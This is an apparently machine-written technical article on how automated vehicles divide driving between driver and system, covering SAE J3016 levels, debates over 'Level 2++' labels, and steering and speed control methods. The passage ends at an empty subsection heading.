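# Full, partial and assistive control of automated vehicles

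## The driving task and the ways to divide it

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle in which a computer system does some or all of the driving. Some cars only add a slight pull to the steering wheel when the car drifts towards the edge of the lane. Others hold their lane and speed for an hour on a motorway while the driver watches, and some taxis carry passengers across a city with nobody behind the wheel.

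In assistive control, the driver drives while the system adds to, resists, limits or briefly corrects the driver's inputs. In partial control, the system steers, controls speed or both for sustained periods, while the driver supervises and does the rest of the driving. In full control, the system does all the driving within stated conditions, with or without a person on call. The industry usually grades automation from level 0 to level 5, following the standard J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from SAE International, an association of engineers in the aerospace, car and commercial-vehicle industries. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) call J3016 today's prevalent scheme in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, but found a mismatch between the clarity it offers and what its users understand.

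Designing or judging a division of control requires knowing who commands the vehicle, who watches, and how long the watcher has to act. Different parties can command and watch even in a simple case. In one of SAE International's examples, a driver gets out near a parking space and holds down a button on the key fob. The system steers and brakes the car into the space while the driver watches its path from outside. If a dog runs into the path, the driver stops the car by releasing the button, and has about as long to do so as the dog takes to reach the car.

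### What driving consists of

J. A. Michon divided driving into three levels in 1985, and later descriptions commonly follow that scheme. Strategic effort is planning the trip, including whether to go, when, where and by which route. Tactical effort is choosing manoeuvres in traffic, such as whether to overtake, when to change lanes and what speed suits the road. Operational effort is making the continual small corrections to steering, brake and accelerator that keep the car in its lane, and reacting in a split second to a sudden obstacle.

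Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018) attach time scales to these levels in *The "Out-of-the-Loop" concept in automated driving*. Operational control takes place over milliseconds to seconds, manoeuvres over seconds to minutes, and navigation over minutes to hours. They draw the levels as nested loops because each affects the others. For example, a driver who wants the next exit changes lanes sooner, and the lane change affects which vehicles the driver must steer around.

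The time scales also vary with road and traffic conditions. On a straight, empty road, a driver may have to respond to something only every few minutes. In stop-and-go traffic, keeping a safe distance from the car in front is almost continuous work.

SAE International's "dynamic driving task", or simply the driving task, takes in the tactical and operational levels and leaves out the strategic one. A navigation program that picks the whole route therefore does none of the driving task. J3016 lists six subtasks:

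- lateral control, which is control of steering
- longitudinal control, which is control of speed through the engine or motor and the brakes
- monitoring the surroundings, which means detecting, recognising and classifying objects and events and preparing a response
- carrying out that response
- planning manoeuvres
- making the vehicle noticeable, with lights, horn, signals and gestures

For most purposes, the list reduces to steering, speed control, and detecting and responding to events. Steering and speed each have an obvious actuator, a device that carries out commands, so it is easy to tell whether the driver or the system controls them. Detection is harder to divide because it has no actuator and because steering and speed control also depend on it. SAE International counts finding the car's position between the lane lines as part of lateral control, so any system that steers must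 detect something. But a system can follow painted lines very well and still miss a mattress lying between them. At levels 1 and 2, the system does only the limited detection that its own steering or speed control requires, and the driver must do the rest.

### Slowing behind a lorry

An automated driving system usually works as a chain of sensing, planning, control and actuation. Suppose a car doing 100 km/h comes up behind a lorry doing 80. Radar and camera detect the lorry 100 metres ahead, and the sensing software estimates its lane, distance and speed. The planning software selects an action, here staying in lane behind the lorry, and calculates how the car's speed should fall from 100 to 80 as the gap closes. The control software turns that plan into commands, first to reduce drive from the engine or motor and then, if the car is still closing too fast, to apply the brakes. The actuators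 carry out the commands. The sensors then measure the new gap, and the chain repeats many times a second until the car is following at a steady distance.

A human driver also senses, decides and acts, so designers can divide the work between driver and system at almost any point. A collision warning does the sensing and leaves the rest to the driver. Other features carry out every step, including operating the actuators, but only for one part of the driving task or one kind of emergency.

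Adaptive cruise control holds a speed that the driver has set and slows the car to keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. Ordinary cruise control holds the speed regardless of traffic. Lane centring steers continuously to keep the car near the middle of its lane. Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes when a collision with something ahead is imminent. SAE International excludes emergency braking from its scheme of driving automation because a momentary intervention does not change the driver's role.

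When adaptive cruise control is engaged behind the lorry, it does all the slowing, but the driver still decides whether to stay behind the lorry or overtake it. The system has taken over longitudinal control, while manoeuvre planning remains with the driver.

### Sharing control and trading it

The standard vocabulary for dividing a task between a person and a computer comes from research on undersea vehicles. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people operate these vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance, with a computer doing part of the job. The person and the computer share control when they work on the same task at the same time, and trade control when they work on it at different times.

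*Shared control versus traded control in driving* (De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) applies the distinction between shared and traded control to cars. In its example, a driver uses adaptive cruise control and a steering wheel that applies guiding forces while the driver steers. Steering is shared, because the driver and the automation act on it at once, and speed is traded. Without the cruise control, steering is still shared but speed is manual. If an accelerator pedal that applies guiding forces to the driver's foot replaces the cruise control, both are shared. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether a car has shared or traded control without specifying the input.

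People in the field use "shared control" more loosely than this, often for any arrangement in which the automation is imperfect and the human still has an important role. De Winter and colleagues object that many such arrangements are traded control, with a person monitoring while the machine acts. They adopt a stricter test from earlier work by Abbink and others, which requires the human and the automation to act together on a task that either could do alone under the right conditions. Warnings fail this test because the person still makes the decision and acts on it. The stabilising computers in some military aircraft also fail, because no pilot could keep those aircraft in the air without them. Anti-lock brakes presumably fail for the same reason, since they release and reapply pressure faster than a foot can.

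Trading control also requires a trigger. Usually the driver presses a button. In an emergency the system may override the driver, which is why de Winter and colleagues class emergency braking as traded control. A vehicle may also change mode at a set location, or return to manual driving when it detects that the driver is distracted. That last trigger looks risky unless something first regains the driver's attention, since it hands control to a distracted driver.

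The distinction between shared and traded control does not correspond exactly to the one between assistive, partial and full control. A steering wheel that guides the driver's hands provides shared, assistive control. Emergency braking is traded but also assistive, because it briefly corrects the driver and then returns control. Adaptive cruise control is traded and partial. A driverless taxi's control is traded and full, because the automation performs the whole driving task for the whole trip. A designer who knows only that control is traded still has to find out how long the automation will have it and what the person should do in the meantime.

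### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

A control loop is the cycle of sensing, acting and sensing the result, and engineers have long described people as being in or out of it. Merat and colleagues trace one of the earliest uses of this description to a 1972 patent on automated aircraft control. Their paper came out of a working group of researchers and carmakers from Europe, North America and Japan, who found early on that they disagreed about what "the loop" was.

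These definitions depend on whether a person physically controls the vehicle and whether they monitor the driving situation. A driver who does both is in the loop. One who has given up physical control but still monitors is on the loop. A person who does not monitor is out of the loop, even if they are steering a conventional car by hand while reading a phone. Under these definitions, the positions lie on a continuum. For instance, if a system does the steering but the driver feels its forces through the wheel, the driver stays partly in the steering loop.

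Merat and colleagues require a person who is monitoring in this sense to understand how the situation will develop, including what the automated system is about to do, as well as watch. The person doesn't have to look at the road constantly. SAE International points out that drivers of ordinary cars glance away to tune a radio or adjust the heating and still watch the road well enough. A supervising driver monitors the system but also steps in when it does something inappropriate and completes whatever part of the driving task it leaves undone. If adaptive cruise control lets the gap to the car ahead shrink in a bend, the supervising driver is meant to notice and brake without waiting for an alert.

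At level 3 the system does the whole driving task and issues a takeover request when it needs the person to drive. The person need not watch the road, but has to be what SAE International calls receptive. The standard compares this to the way people notice and respond to a fire alarm without having monitored it. The person should also take over after some evident vehicle failures, such as a burst tyre that pulls the car to one side, even if no request comes. A passenger, by contrast, has no role in operating the vehicle.

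SAE's roles describe what the design requires of a person, which may differ from what the person does. A driver who fails to watch the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver, and a person who has fallen asleep at level 3 still has the role of responding to a takeover request. The loop definitions describe actual behaviour. Assessing a real system requires both, because the dangerous cases are those in which the design requires a supervisor but the person in the seat is out of the loop.

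Merat and colleagues cite research from the 1970s and 1980s in which pilots outside the manual control loop were slower to detect changes in the controlled system's behaviour, and recovered less well, than those who had stayed in it. This evidence comes from aviation, and Merat and colleagues ask for more studies in road vehicles under real conditions. They also leave open whether a driver can safely go from out of the loop straight back into it without a period of monitoring first, a question on which Level 3 depends heavily.

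### How long the watcher has

Two of SAE International's failure examples show how much the time allowed for a person to take over can differ. In one, a camera fault stops a level 1 steering feature from reliably detecting the lane markings, so the feature displays a message and disengages, and the driver must resume steering immediately. In the other, a radar fails on a level 3 system, which prompts the person to take over and keeps driving for several seconds while slowing down. J3016 does not specify how many seconds. At levels 4 and 5, the vehicle must be able to reach a safe stop without any help, so its safety does not depend on how quickly a person reacts.

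Failures are harder for the driver to handle when the system gives no message. Suppose adaptive cruise control does not respond to the lorry in the earlier example. At a closing speed of 20 km/h, the car takes 18 seconds to close the 100-metre gap, which gives the driver ample time. If the lorry is standing still at the end of a queue and the car is travelling at 100 km/h, the car covers the same distance in 3.6 seconds. A hard stop from that speed, at a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, takes 48 metres, so the driver has a little under two seconds to see the problem and press the brake.

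Even that figure is too optimistic for a supervising driver, who has good reason to expect the car to brake by itself and may notice the fault only when it doesn't. If the system normally starts to slow the car at 70 metres and the driver waits until then to see whether it will, about 0.8 seconds remain.

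## How to tell which kind of control a system has

Whether the driver or the system has to deal with that stationary lorry depends on the kind of control, which is hard to judge from watching the car. Two cars can steer, accelerate and brake by themselves on the same motorway while one needs a watchful driver and the other lets the person behind the wheel read a book. Five questions, asked in order about one feature at a time, will usually separate them:

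1. Does the feature act only for a moment, or is its action sustained? If it only intervenes briefly, it is Level 0 and its control is assistive.
2. Does it command steering, speed or both, and does the driver work the same input at the same time? If the car would leave its lane or lose its gap without the driver's own steering or pedal work, control is still assistive. Otherwise, one input points to Level 1 and both to Level 2.
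3. Who completes the detection of events and the response to them? If the driver does, control is partial and the level stays at 1 or 2. If the system does, control is full and the level is at least 3.
4. Who performs the fallback when the system fails or leaves its operating domain? If a person must be ready to, the feature is Level 3. If the system always can, it is Level 4 or 5.
5. Does the operating domain have limits? If so, the feature is Level 4. If it can drive wherever a typically skilled person reasonably could, it is Level 5.

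SAE International grades features by a similar sequence, but first excludes momentary interventions. The part about simultaneous inputs comes from the distinction between shared and traded control.

### The less obvious answers

SAE International calls a feature "sustained" only if it works between external events and also responds to them. An external event is anything on the road that calls for a response, such as another vehicle, a lane marking or a sign. Emergency braking doesn't work between events, and conventional cruise control doesn't respond to them, so both are Level 0. Adaptive cruise control works between events and responds to them, so it is Level 1.

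A steering wheel that guides the driver's hands all the time is harder to place. It works without a break, but it doesn't do the steering either. It helps to imagine that the driver contributes nothing for a few seconds in a gentle bend. If the car would run out of its lane, the driver is still steering and the control is assistive. If the car would follow the bend, the system is steering, even if the maker insists on hands on the wheel. (The maker's description should settle this; it isn't something to try in traffic.)

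The test for detection and response is whether the system completes the task. A Level 2 feature may even stop at red lights, but the driver still completes detection and response by catching whatever the feature misses. In SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), Barbara Wendling, who chaired the J3016 committee, said a maker cannot claim that a vehicle does the whole driving task "except sometimes it screws up, so you have to continue paying attention".

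Fallback is easy to misjudge because some systems that rely on a person can also stop by themselves. A Level 3 car may pull onto the hard shoulder after a fault, but it is still Level 3 if it would need the driver when the same fault occurred on a bridge with no shoulder. A Level 4 system must be able to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state, on its own whenever it needs to. Some Level 2 cars also brake to a halt when the driver stops responding, but they remain Level 2 because the driver is supposed to supervise at all times.

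A system can still be Level 5 if it pulls over to wait out a white-out snowstorm, because a human driver would have to do the same. A system that can drive on every road in the United States but isn't legally allowed to enter Canada could also be Level 5, since the limit isn't technical.

### The six levels and the three kinds of control

The table follows the April 2021 edition of J3016, except for its last column.

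| Level and SAE's name | Steering and speed | Completes detection and response | Fallback | Operating domain | Kind of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable | Manual, or assistive if a feature adds to or corrects the driver's inputs |
| 1, Driver assistance | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited | Partial |
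| 2, Partial driving automation | System does both | Driver | Driver | Limited | Partial |
| 3, Conditional driving automation | System | System | Person on call, who becomes the driver | Limited | Full |
| 4, High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited | Full |
| 5, Full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited | Full |

The grouping into assistive, partial and full control is a working convention, not SAE International's own, and its terms sometimes conflict with SAE's. SAE's "partial driving automation" means only Level 2, while partial control also includes Level 1. SAE reserves "full" for Level 5 and considers it wrong to call a Level 4 city taxi fully automated, because someone who can't drive would still need another way to travel outside the taxi's area. SAE also discourages loose use of "control", which has different meanings in engineering and in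 law. Giving the SAE level alongside the kind of control avoids most of these misunderstandings.

Adaptive cruise control on its own counts as partial control because it takes over one part of the driving task for as long as it is on, and the driver has to supervise that part. The label is awkward because the driver steers the whole time, and most owners would probably call the feature an aid. Conventional cruise control is an even odder case because it is Level 0, and so falls under assistive control, even though it may hold the car's speed for an hour with the driver's foot off the pedals.

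At Level 2, control is called partial even though the system moves every actuator needed for steering and speed, and a passenger might say that the car is driving itself. "Partial" refers to how the driving task is divided between the system and the driver. The driver is still responsible for the driving task, including everything that the system fails to notice, so the driver's share can be large even when their hands and feet are still. At Level 3, control is full in the sense that the system does the whole driving task, but the design still depends on a person for the fallback.

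The 2021 edition is still the one to use. A standards retailer listed it as SAE International's latest in March 2026. SAE International also publishes a technically equivalent text with ISO, the International Organization for Standardization. In September 2026, the British standards body BSI listed the joint text as current but under review. Work on its replacement began in August 2023, so a contract or regulation that uses the levels should name the edition.

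### Six features classified

Automatic emergency braking needs only the question about duration. Its action is momentary, so it is Level 0 and assistive, however hard it brakes.

Lane-keeping torque is a short push on the steering wheel when the car nears the edge of its lane. Because it is momentary, it is also Level 0 and assistive. Product names don't reliably distinguish it from lane centring, which is Level 1 and partial. Lane-keeping torque stops once the car is back in its lane, while lane centring continues to steer.

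Ford's BlueCruise steers and controls speed on mapped stretches of motorway, and the driver may take both hands off the wheel. The driver must still watch the road and deal with whatever the system misses, so BlueCruise is Level 2, or partial control, even though it is hands-free. In her interview with SAE International, Wendling placed General Motors' similar Super Cruise at Level 2. Super Cruise does not guarantee a warning when something goes wrong, so the driver must be ready to take over at any time.

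Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) chooses lanes, turns at junctions and follows a route through a city, so it does much of the manoeuvre planning as well as controlling steering and speed. Tesla requires the driver to supervise throughout, which makes the system Level 2, or partial, even if it drives for a month without a mistake.

Drive Pilot, a motorway system that Mercedes-Benz first sold in Germany in 2022, does all the detection and response while it is on, and the driver may look away from the road. It therefore has full control, but it is Level 3 because the driver must still take over on request.

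A Waymo taxi is Level 4 because it carries passengers with nobody in the driver's seat, performs its own fallback and works only within set areas. Božović (2026), in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation*, also classifies it as Level 4. An empty driver's seat does not prove Level 4, though, because the classification also depends on what remote staff do. Suppose a double-parked van blocks a driverless car's lane, and passing it means crossing a double yellow line. As Wendling explained to SAE International, the car is Level 4 if a remote worker sends it instructions and it makes the manoeuvre itself, but Level 3 if the worker steers it past the van with a joystick.

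### Common errors

Automation levels should be assigned to individual features, though people often assign them to whole cars. One vehicle may offer Level 1 adaptive cruise control, Level 2 motorway assistance, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature and Level 4 valet parking, and SAE International puts it at Level 0 when all of them are off. *We're Using the Wrong Tools to Educate Drivers About Vehicle Automation* (Streetsblog USA, 2021) describes a hypothetical car that lets its driver sleep on the motorway at Level 4 but needs them awake and driving on local streets. Calling it "a Level 4 car" would be dangerous for a driver about to leave the motorway.

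A system's level does not indicate its safety or crash rate. SAE International uses the numbers as names for categories, not as rankings of merit or sophistication. Driverless airport shuttles have been Level 4 for decades, helped by fixed routes and barriers that keep everything else out. A Level 3 system on open roads, in mixed traffic and bad weather, needs far more capability.

Product names are an even worse guide. Critics have complained since at least 2019, in The Truth About Cars' *Calling for Clarity*, that carmakers' own terms could lead customers to overrate their systems. Even the generic word "self-driving" is unreliable. SAE International avoids it because people use it to mean a car with no driver present, a car in which nobody is doing the driving task, or a car whose system does any part of that task. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to J3016, gives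 buyers a better test by treating anyone who is expected to pay attention as still driving.

### Criticism of the levels and the "Level 2++" label

Kim and colleagues found that J3016 is less clear to its users than it looks, and consumers have similar trouble with it. *Towards a Human-Centric Taxonomy of Automation Types*, from the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used surveys to compare SAE's six levels with a set of terms written for the public. The new terms had mixed benefits. With both sets, people were best at telling the extremes apart, which led to a proposal to use just two words, "driving" and "riding". That would remove the worst confusion, between Level 2 and the levels above it. But Level 3 fits neither word well, because the person rides until a takeover request arrives and then has to drive.

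Wendling answered in the SAE International interview that J3016 is an engineering standard and isn't really aimed at the public. She added that people could not have these arguments without its vocabulary. This is only partly convincing, because J3016's own guiding principles include being useful in the media and public discourse. Wendling also conceded that the committee had found no correct way to show detection and response in its public chart. That is a serious gap, since a buyer needs that information to tell Level 2 from Level 3. The standard has at least come to take more account of its users. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024) describes how it began with common technical terms and later expanded to recognise human roles.

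Labels such as "Level 2+" and "Level 2++" have caused a sharper dispute because they have no formal definition. SAE International's podcast episode *Regulation, Risk, and the Rise of L2++* (2026) lists Nvidia, Mobileye, Qualcomm, Stellantis and Mercedes-Benz among the companies that use such terms. Makers tend to apply them to supervised systems that can do more than stay in a lane and keep a gap to the vehicle ahead. One example is Mercedes-Benz's MB.Drive Assist Pro, a "point-to-point" driver-assistance system. Walford (2026) reports in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* that its American launch begins in selected California cities in December 2026.

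In a post reproduced in The Next Web's *SAE's vehicle automation classification system is bunk*, Liza Dixon asked whether "L2+" meant Level 2 and higher, an advanced Level 2 or "Level 2 too". The Autopian's *There Is No Such Thing As Level 2 Autonomy* accuses Mercedes-Benz of confusing supervision with sophistication. Level 2 means that a person must watch all the time, however sophisticated the system is.

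SAE's J3016 rules out fractional levels such as 2.5 because they would blur who does what, and Wendling told SAE International that "there are no in-betweens". She expected legal liability, and rivals ready to complain, to deter makers from selling a Level 2 feature as Level 3. A maker that advertises "Level 2++" avoids that risk, since it claims a more capable car while leaving the driver responsible. One question in the 2026 podcast is whether worries about liability are slowing the move to Level 3.

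Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated-vehicle safety, would rather define the label "Level 2+" than ban it. In Safe Autonomy's *Time to Formally Define Level 2+ Vehicle Automation* (2024), he proposes that it should mean a Level 2 feature that can also change its path through junctions or interchanges, and that regulators should treat it like Level 3. His reason is that these systems are already on the road and harming people. J3016 can also distinguish these systems, because it describes a feature by its level and operating domain together. "Level 2, on city streets with junctions" is more informative than "Level 2++". But a regulator who writes rules by level number alone will group that system with one that only follows a motorway lane, which Koopman's proposal would prevent.

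SAE International accepts that no set of tests could conclusively verify a feature's level. The manufacturer assigns the level according to what it designed the feature to do. A prototype intended for Level 4 is therefore Level 4 even while a test driver supervises it, whereas a production car whose owner does much the same job may be Level 2. SAE's defence is that J3016 is a convention for classifying features and imposes no requirements on them. Anyone judging a system should answer the five questions from its manual and design documents, then check separately whether it can do what its level implies.

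### Defining a level by the actions the automation may choose

In *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025) define levels of automation in a way that a computer can check. HCPS are human-centred cyber-physical systems, in which people and automation do a job together. They treat each level as a design variant, defined by the set of actions the automation may choose. Actions it doesn't control, such as those of the driver and other traffic, go into a separate, uncontrollable set.

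The designer then treats driving as a game between the two sides. A strategy is a rule for choosing an action in every situation that can arise. The automation wins if it has a strategy that keeps the car out of every unsafe state whatever the other side does. If software finds such a strategy, the action set is sufficient for the modelled task. If not, the designer adds actions or improves the model of the driver, and tries again. In the lorry example, an automation that can only sound a warning loses against a driver who may ignore it. Adding the brakes to its action set may let it win, if it can brake early and hard enough.

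Hajnorouzi and colleagues tried the method on a simulated car following another along a single lane. Their driver was a computer model of human thought, which they reduced to a simpler machine with 13 states and 52 transitions between them. Their controller watches the time headway, which is the gap divided by the following car's speed, and the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. It has three modes:

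- In nominal mode, it passes on the driver's chosen acceleration unchanged.
- In advisory mode, it prompts the driver to check the gap again.
- In intervention mode, it overrides the driver and brakes.

The example thresholds are 1.5 seconds of headway (about 42 metres at 100 km/h) and 2 seconds to collision. At one step, the simulated driver chose to speed up, but the controller braked instead.

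The software found a winning strategy for a modest safety goal, which was that the following car must never reach or pass the one in front before the destination. This goal rules out a collision but does not require a safe gap. At two steps in nominal mode in the printed sample of results, the acceleration applied differs from the driver's choice, and at one of them the car sped up although the driver chose to slow down. Hajnorouzi and colleagues do not explain this. They also had not yet run the loop that improves the driver model after a failure, and they tested only one design, so the study does not compare levels of automation. By SAE's rules that design would be Level 0, because it only warns and briefly intervenes.

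An action set alone also cannot distinguish partial from full control, because BlueCruise and a driverless taxi can both command the steering, motor and brakes. In the game, the difference would have to come from the model of the person. A Level 2 design may rely on a driver who watches the road and brakes when the system misses something, while a Level 4 design must win the game even if everyone in the car is asleep. A designer could use the method to find out how attentive the driver needs to be, but the answer would be only as reliable as the model of the driver.

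## Turning a selected action into engine, steering and brake commands

In Hajnorouzi and colleagues' game, the automation wins by choosing actions such as "brake", but a real brake unit needs a pressure, a steering motor needs an angle or a torque, and an engine needs a throttle position. The control layer supplies these numbers many times a second and corrects them when the car does not respond as planned. It does much the same job in a Level 1 lane-centring feature as in a driverless taxi.

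### From manoeuvre to correction

Suppose a car is travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) towards a bend, and the planning software selects "stay in lane and slow down". The action then goes through the steps below. The rates are typical, and designs vary.

| Step | Result | Times per second | Where it usually runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the manoeuvre | "Stay in lane, slow down" | 1–10 | Driving computer |
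| Plan a path with speeds | A list of waypoints, each with a position, heading and speed | 5–20 | Driving computer |
| Set targets | A curvature and an acceleration | 20–100 | Driving computer |
| Make actuator requests | Steering angle or torque, motor torque or throttle, brake pressure | 20–100 | Driving computer or a separate vehicle interface |
| Carry out the requests | Movement of the wheels, motor and brakes | Several hundred or more | Control units inside the steering, motor and brakes |
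| Measure and correct | Errors in position, heading and speed | 20–100 | Vehicle sensors and driving computer |

Curvature is one divided by the radius of the turn, so a bend with a 400 m radius has a curvature of 0.0025 per metre. Curvature is easier to calculate with than radius because it is zero on a straight road, where the radius is infinite.

Autoware, an open-source driving platform, has a default control step of 0.03 seconds, or about 33 steps a second (Ishii, 2026, *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*). Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Sim2Real-AD*, controlled a Ford E-Transit van at 20 steps a second. Onboard computing took about 26.8 of the 50 milliseconds in each step, mostly to process the camera image. The neural network took about 2 milliseconds to choose an action, and converting the action into commands took less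 than 1 millisecond.

Control takes little computation, so it can run more often than perception and planning. The extra updates matter because a car at 25 m/s travels 2.5 metres between plans that arrive ten times a second. *Beyond Planning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. When the system held its last command until the next camera update, its driving became much worse at five updates a second. When it recalculated the command 20 times a second from the old image and the car's latest motion, its driving score barely changed.

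### The wheel angle for a given curve

The usual starting point for steering is the bicycle model, which merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into one. If neither tyre slides sideways, each wheel moves in the direction it points. Lines drawn at right angles to the two wheels therefore meet at the centre of the turn. They form a right-angled triangle with the wheelbase $L$ as one side and the turn radius $R$, measured to the rear axle, as the other. The angle at the turn centre equals the front wheel angle $\delta$, so

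$$\tan\delta = \frac{L}{R} = L\kappa, \qquad \delta = \arctan(L\kappa),$$

where $\kappa$ is the curvature. The same model predicts the car's motion. With position $(X, Y)$, heading $\psi$, speed $v$ and acceleration $a$,

$$\dot X = v\cos\psi,\quad \dot Y = v\sin\psi,\quad \dot\psi = \frac{v}{L}\tan\delta,\quad \dot v = a.$$

For a bend with a 400 m radius and a 2.8 m wheelbase, $\delta$ is arctan(2.8/400), or about 0.40 degrees. With a 15:1 steering ratio, the steering wheel turns about 6 degrees. At 25 m/s the sideways acceleration is $v^2/R$ = 625/400, or about 1.56 m/s². These figures assume a steady speed, a level road without banking, a fixed steering ratio and tyres that do not slip sideways.

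The last assumption, that the tyres don't slip sideways, is the weakest. Real tyres must slip slightly to produce any sideways force, and on most family cars the front tyres slip more than the rear ones, so the driver has to steer further as the cornering force rises. If a car needs 2 extra degrees at the wheels for each g of sideways acceleration, a plausible figure, it needs another 0.32 degrees in this bend. The wheel angle is then 0.72 degrees, and the steering wheel turns almost 11 degrees instead of 6. The simple formula works well at parking and city speeds, but on a motorway the control layer needs a better tyre model or feedback to correct the error.

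### Steering back to the path

The bicycle model gives the steering angle for a car that is already on its path. Gusts, road camber and small errors keep pushing the car off the path, so the steering rule also has to bring it back.

Pure pursuit picks a point on the path some distance ahead, called the lookahead distance, and steers along the circular arc that leads there. Put the rear axle at the origin, with $x$ pointing forward and $y$ to the left. An arc that starts straight ahead has its centre at $(0, R)$, so it passes through the target $(x, y)$ if $x^2 + (y-R)^2 = R^2$. Solving for the curvature gives

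$$\kappa = \frac{1}{R} = \frac{2y}{x^2+y^2}.$$

The bicycle model then turns $\kappa$ into a wheel angle. Pure pursuit tolerates a rough path and has only one setting to tune, the lookahead distance, but that setting has a large effect. If a car at 25 m/s is half a metre to one side of a straight path, a 10 m lookahead calls for a sideways acceleration of 6.25 m/s², which is close to an emergency swerve. A 25 m lookahead calls for 1 m/s². Designers therefore usually lengthen the lookahead as speed rises, although this makes the car cut corners slightly.

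The Stanley rule takes its name from the Stanford University car that won a desert race for driverless vehicles in 2005. It works from the point on the path nearest the front axle:

$$\delta = \psi_e + \arctan\left(\frac{k\,e}{v}\right).$$

Here $\psi_e$ is the path's heading minus the car's, $e$ is the sideways distance from the front axle to the path, and $k$ is a gain. The first term points the front wheels parallel to the path, and the second turns them towards it. In the bicycle model, a small sideways error shrinks at a rate of about $k$ per second at any speed. Unlike pure pursuit, the rule doesn't cut corners, but it has no preview, so it corrects only after an error appears. Because it divides by speed, the steering is twitchy when the car is almost stationary, so designers often add a constant to $v$. *APIKS* (Zacchi, Clementi and Mata, 2025) pairs this rule with a separate speed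 controller in a small framework for prototyping driving software.

Model predictive control, or MPC, uses a model of the car to predict the next few seconds under many possible sequences of commands. It picks the sequence with the lowest cost, sends only the first command, and repeats the calculation at the next step. A typical cost over $N$ future steps is

$$J = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[q_1 e_i^2 + q_2\psi_{e,i}^2 + q_3(v_i - v_i^{\text{target}})^2 + r_1(\Delta\delta_i)^2 + r_2(\Delta a_i)^2\right].$$

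The $q$ weights penalise straying from the path or the target speed, and the $r$ weights penalise abrupt changes in steering and acceleration. The calculation can also include actuator delays and hard limits on the commands. An MPC controller can therefore start turning before a bend and slow down in time for it, which neither of the simpler rules does by itself.

The weak points of model predictive control (MPC) are its computing time and its reliance on the planned path. Wang and colleagues compared an MPC controller that looked two seconds ahead with a simpler PID controller, which reacts to the current error. On routes without traffic and with a clean path, MPC had the highest driving score in most conditions. In traffic, following a noisier path from a neural network, it scored 79.6 against 83.3 for the PID controller. They attribute the lower score to MPC trying to follow the far end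 of the planned path, which is unreliable. A full cycle with MPC took 45 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, and the limit was 50. Their version evaluates 1,024 trial sequences at every step, and other ways of solving the problem may be faster.

Autoware includes both pure pursuit and MPC for steering. Pure pursuit suits low speeds and rough paths, while MPC is worth its extra complexity when the car is moving fast, the path is reliable and someone has measured how the car responds.

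### Steering units that accept an angle or a torque

A production steering unit accepts a requested angle, a requested torque or both. Given an angle, the unit's controller turns the motor until its sensor reads the requested value. The driving computer only has to convert the road-wheel angle into a steering-wheel angle. Autoware.Auto's *vehicle interface reference implementation*, from an older branch of Autoware, leaves that conversion to the vehicle interface, so Autoware's controller needs to know little more about the car than its wheelbase.

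When the driving computer requests a steering torque, it must calculate how hard to turn the wheel and then check where the wheel ends up. The torque needed to hold a curve rises roughly in proportion to sideways acceleration, with some extra to overcome friction in the steering rack. Banking in the road also changes the torque needed. A torque interface therefore takes more tuning, but it also lets a driver feel and resist the system more easily through the wheel.

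University of the Bundeswehr Munich's *Lateral Control* describes a research vehicle whose steering accepts both angle and torque requests. It uses angle requests, but the university plans to switch to torque for greater accuracy in fast manoeuvres. Although the angle interface is more direct, it relies on the steering unit's built-in angle controller, which adds its own delay and smoothing and which the driving computer can't modify. A torque interface lets the driving computer replace that controller with a faster one.

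Software that works on many makes of car has to handle both torque-controlled and angle-controlled steering. One example is openpilot, comma's open-source driver-assistance software, which uses a production car's own actuators. According to the release notes for *openpilot 0.11*, the software has the current and maximum torque on torque-controlled cars, so it can show directly how close the steering is to its limit. On angle-controlled cars, the largest permitted angle may change with speed, and the software has to estimate the margin from the car's sideways acceleration.

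### Controlling speed

Speed control usually combines a prediction with a correction. The prediction, called feedforward, calculates the force that should produce the target acceleration. Pitschi, Sagmeister and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Control for Autonomous Racing with Combustion Engine Vehicles*, use this equation on a full-size driverless race car:

$$F = \left(m + \frac{J}{r^2}\right)a + F_{\text{drag}} + F_{\text{roll}}.$$

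Here $m$ is the mass, $J$ is the drivetrain's moment of inertia and $r$ is the wheel radius. The term $J/r^2$ accounts for the effort of spinning the drivetrain up or down. The other terms are air drag and rolling resistance.

If the drivetrain term is ignored, an 1,800 kg car needs a total force of 1,800 × 2 = 3,600 N to slow at 2 m/s² from 25 m/s. Air drag supplies about 244 N of it, assuming an air density of 1.2 kg/m³ and a drag area (drag coefficient times frontal area) of 0.65 m². Rolling resistance at 1% of the car's weight supplies another 177 N. Together they give about 420 N, which leaves 3,180 N for the motor and brakes on a level road in still air. By 15 m/s, drag and rolling resistance supply only about 265 N, so the braking request has to rise slightly to keep the same deceleration.

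The correction normally comes from a PID controller, named after its proportional, integral and derivative terms:

$$u = K_p e + K_i\int e\,dt + K_d\frac{de}{dt}.$$

Here $e$ is the difference between the target and measured speed or acceleration, and the three $K$ values are gains. The proportional term reacts to the present error. The integral term adds up past errors and removes a steady error, such as one caused by the 530 N pull of a 3% uphill slope that the prediction left out. The derivative term damps fast changes but amplifies sensor noise, and Ishii set it to zero in tests of Autoware.

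#### Choosing the motor or the brakes

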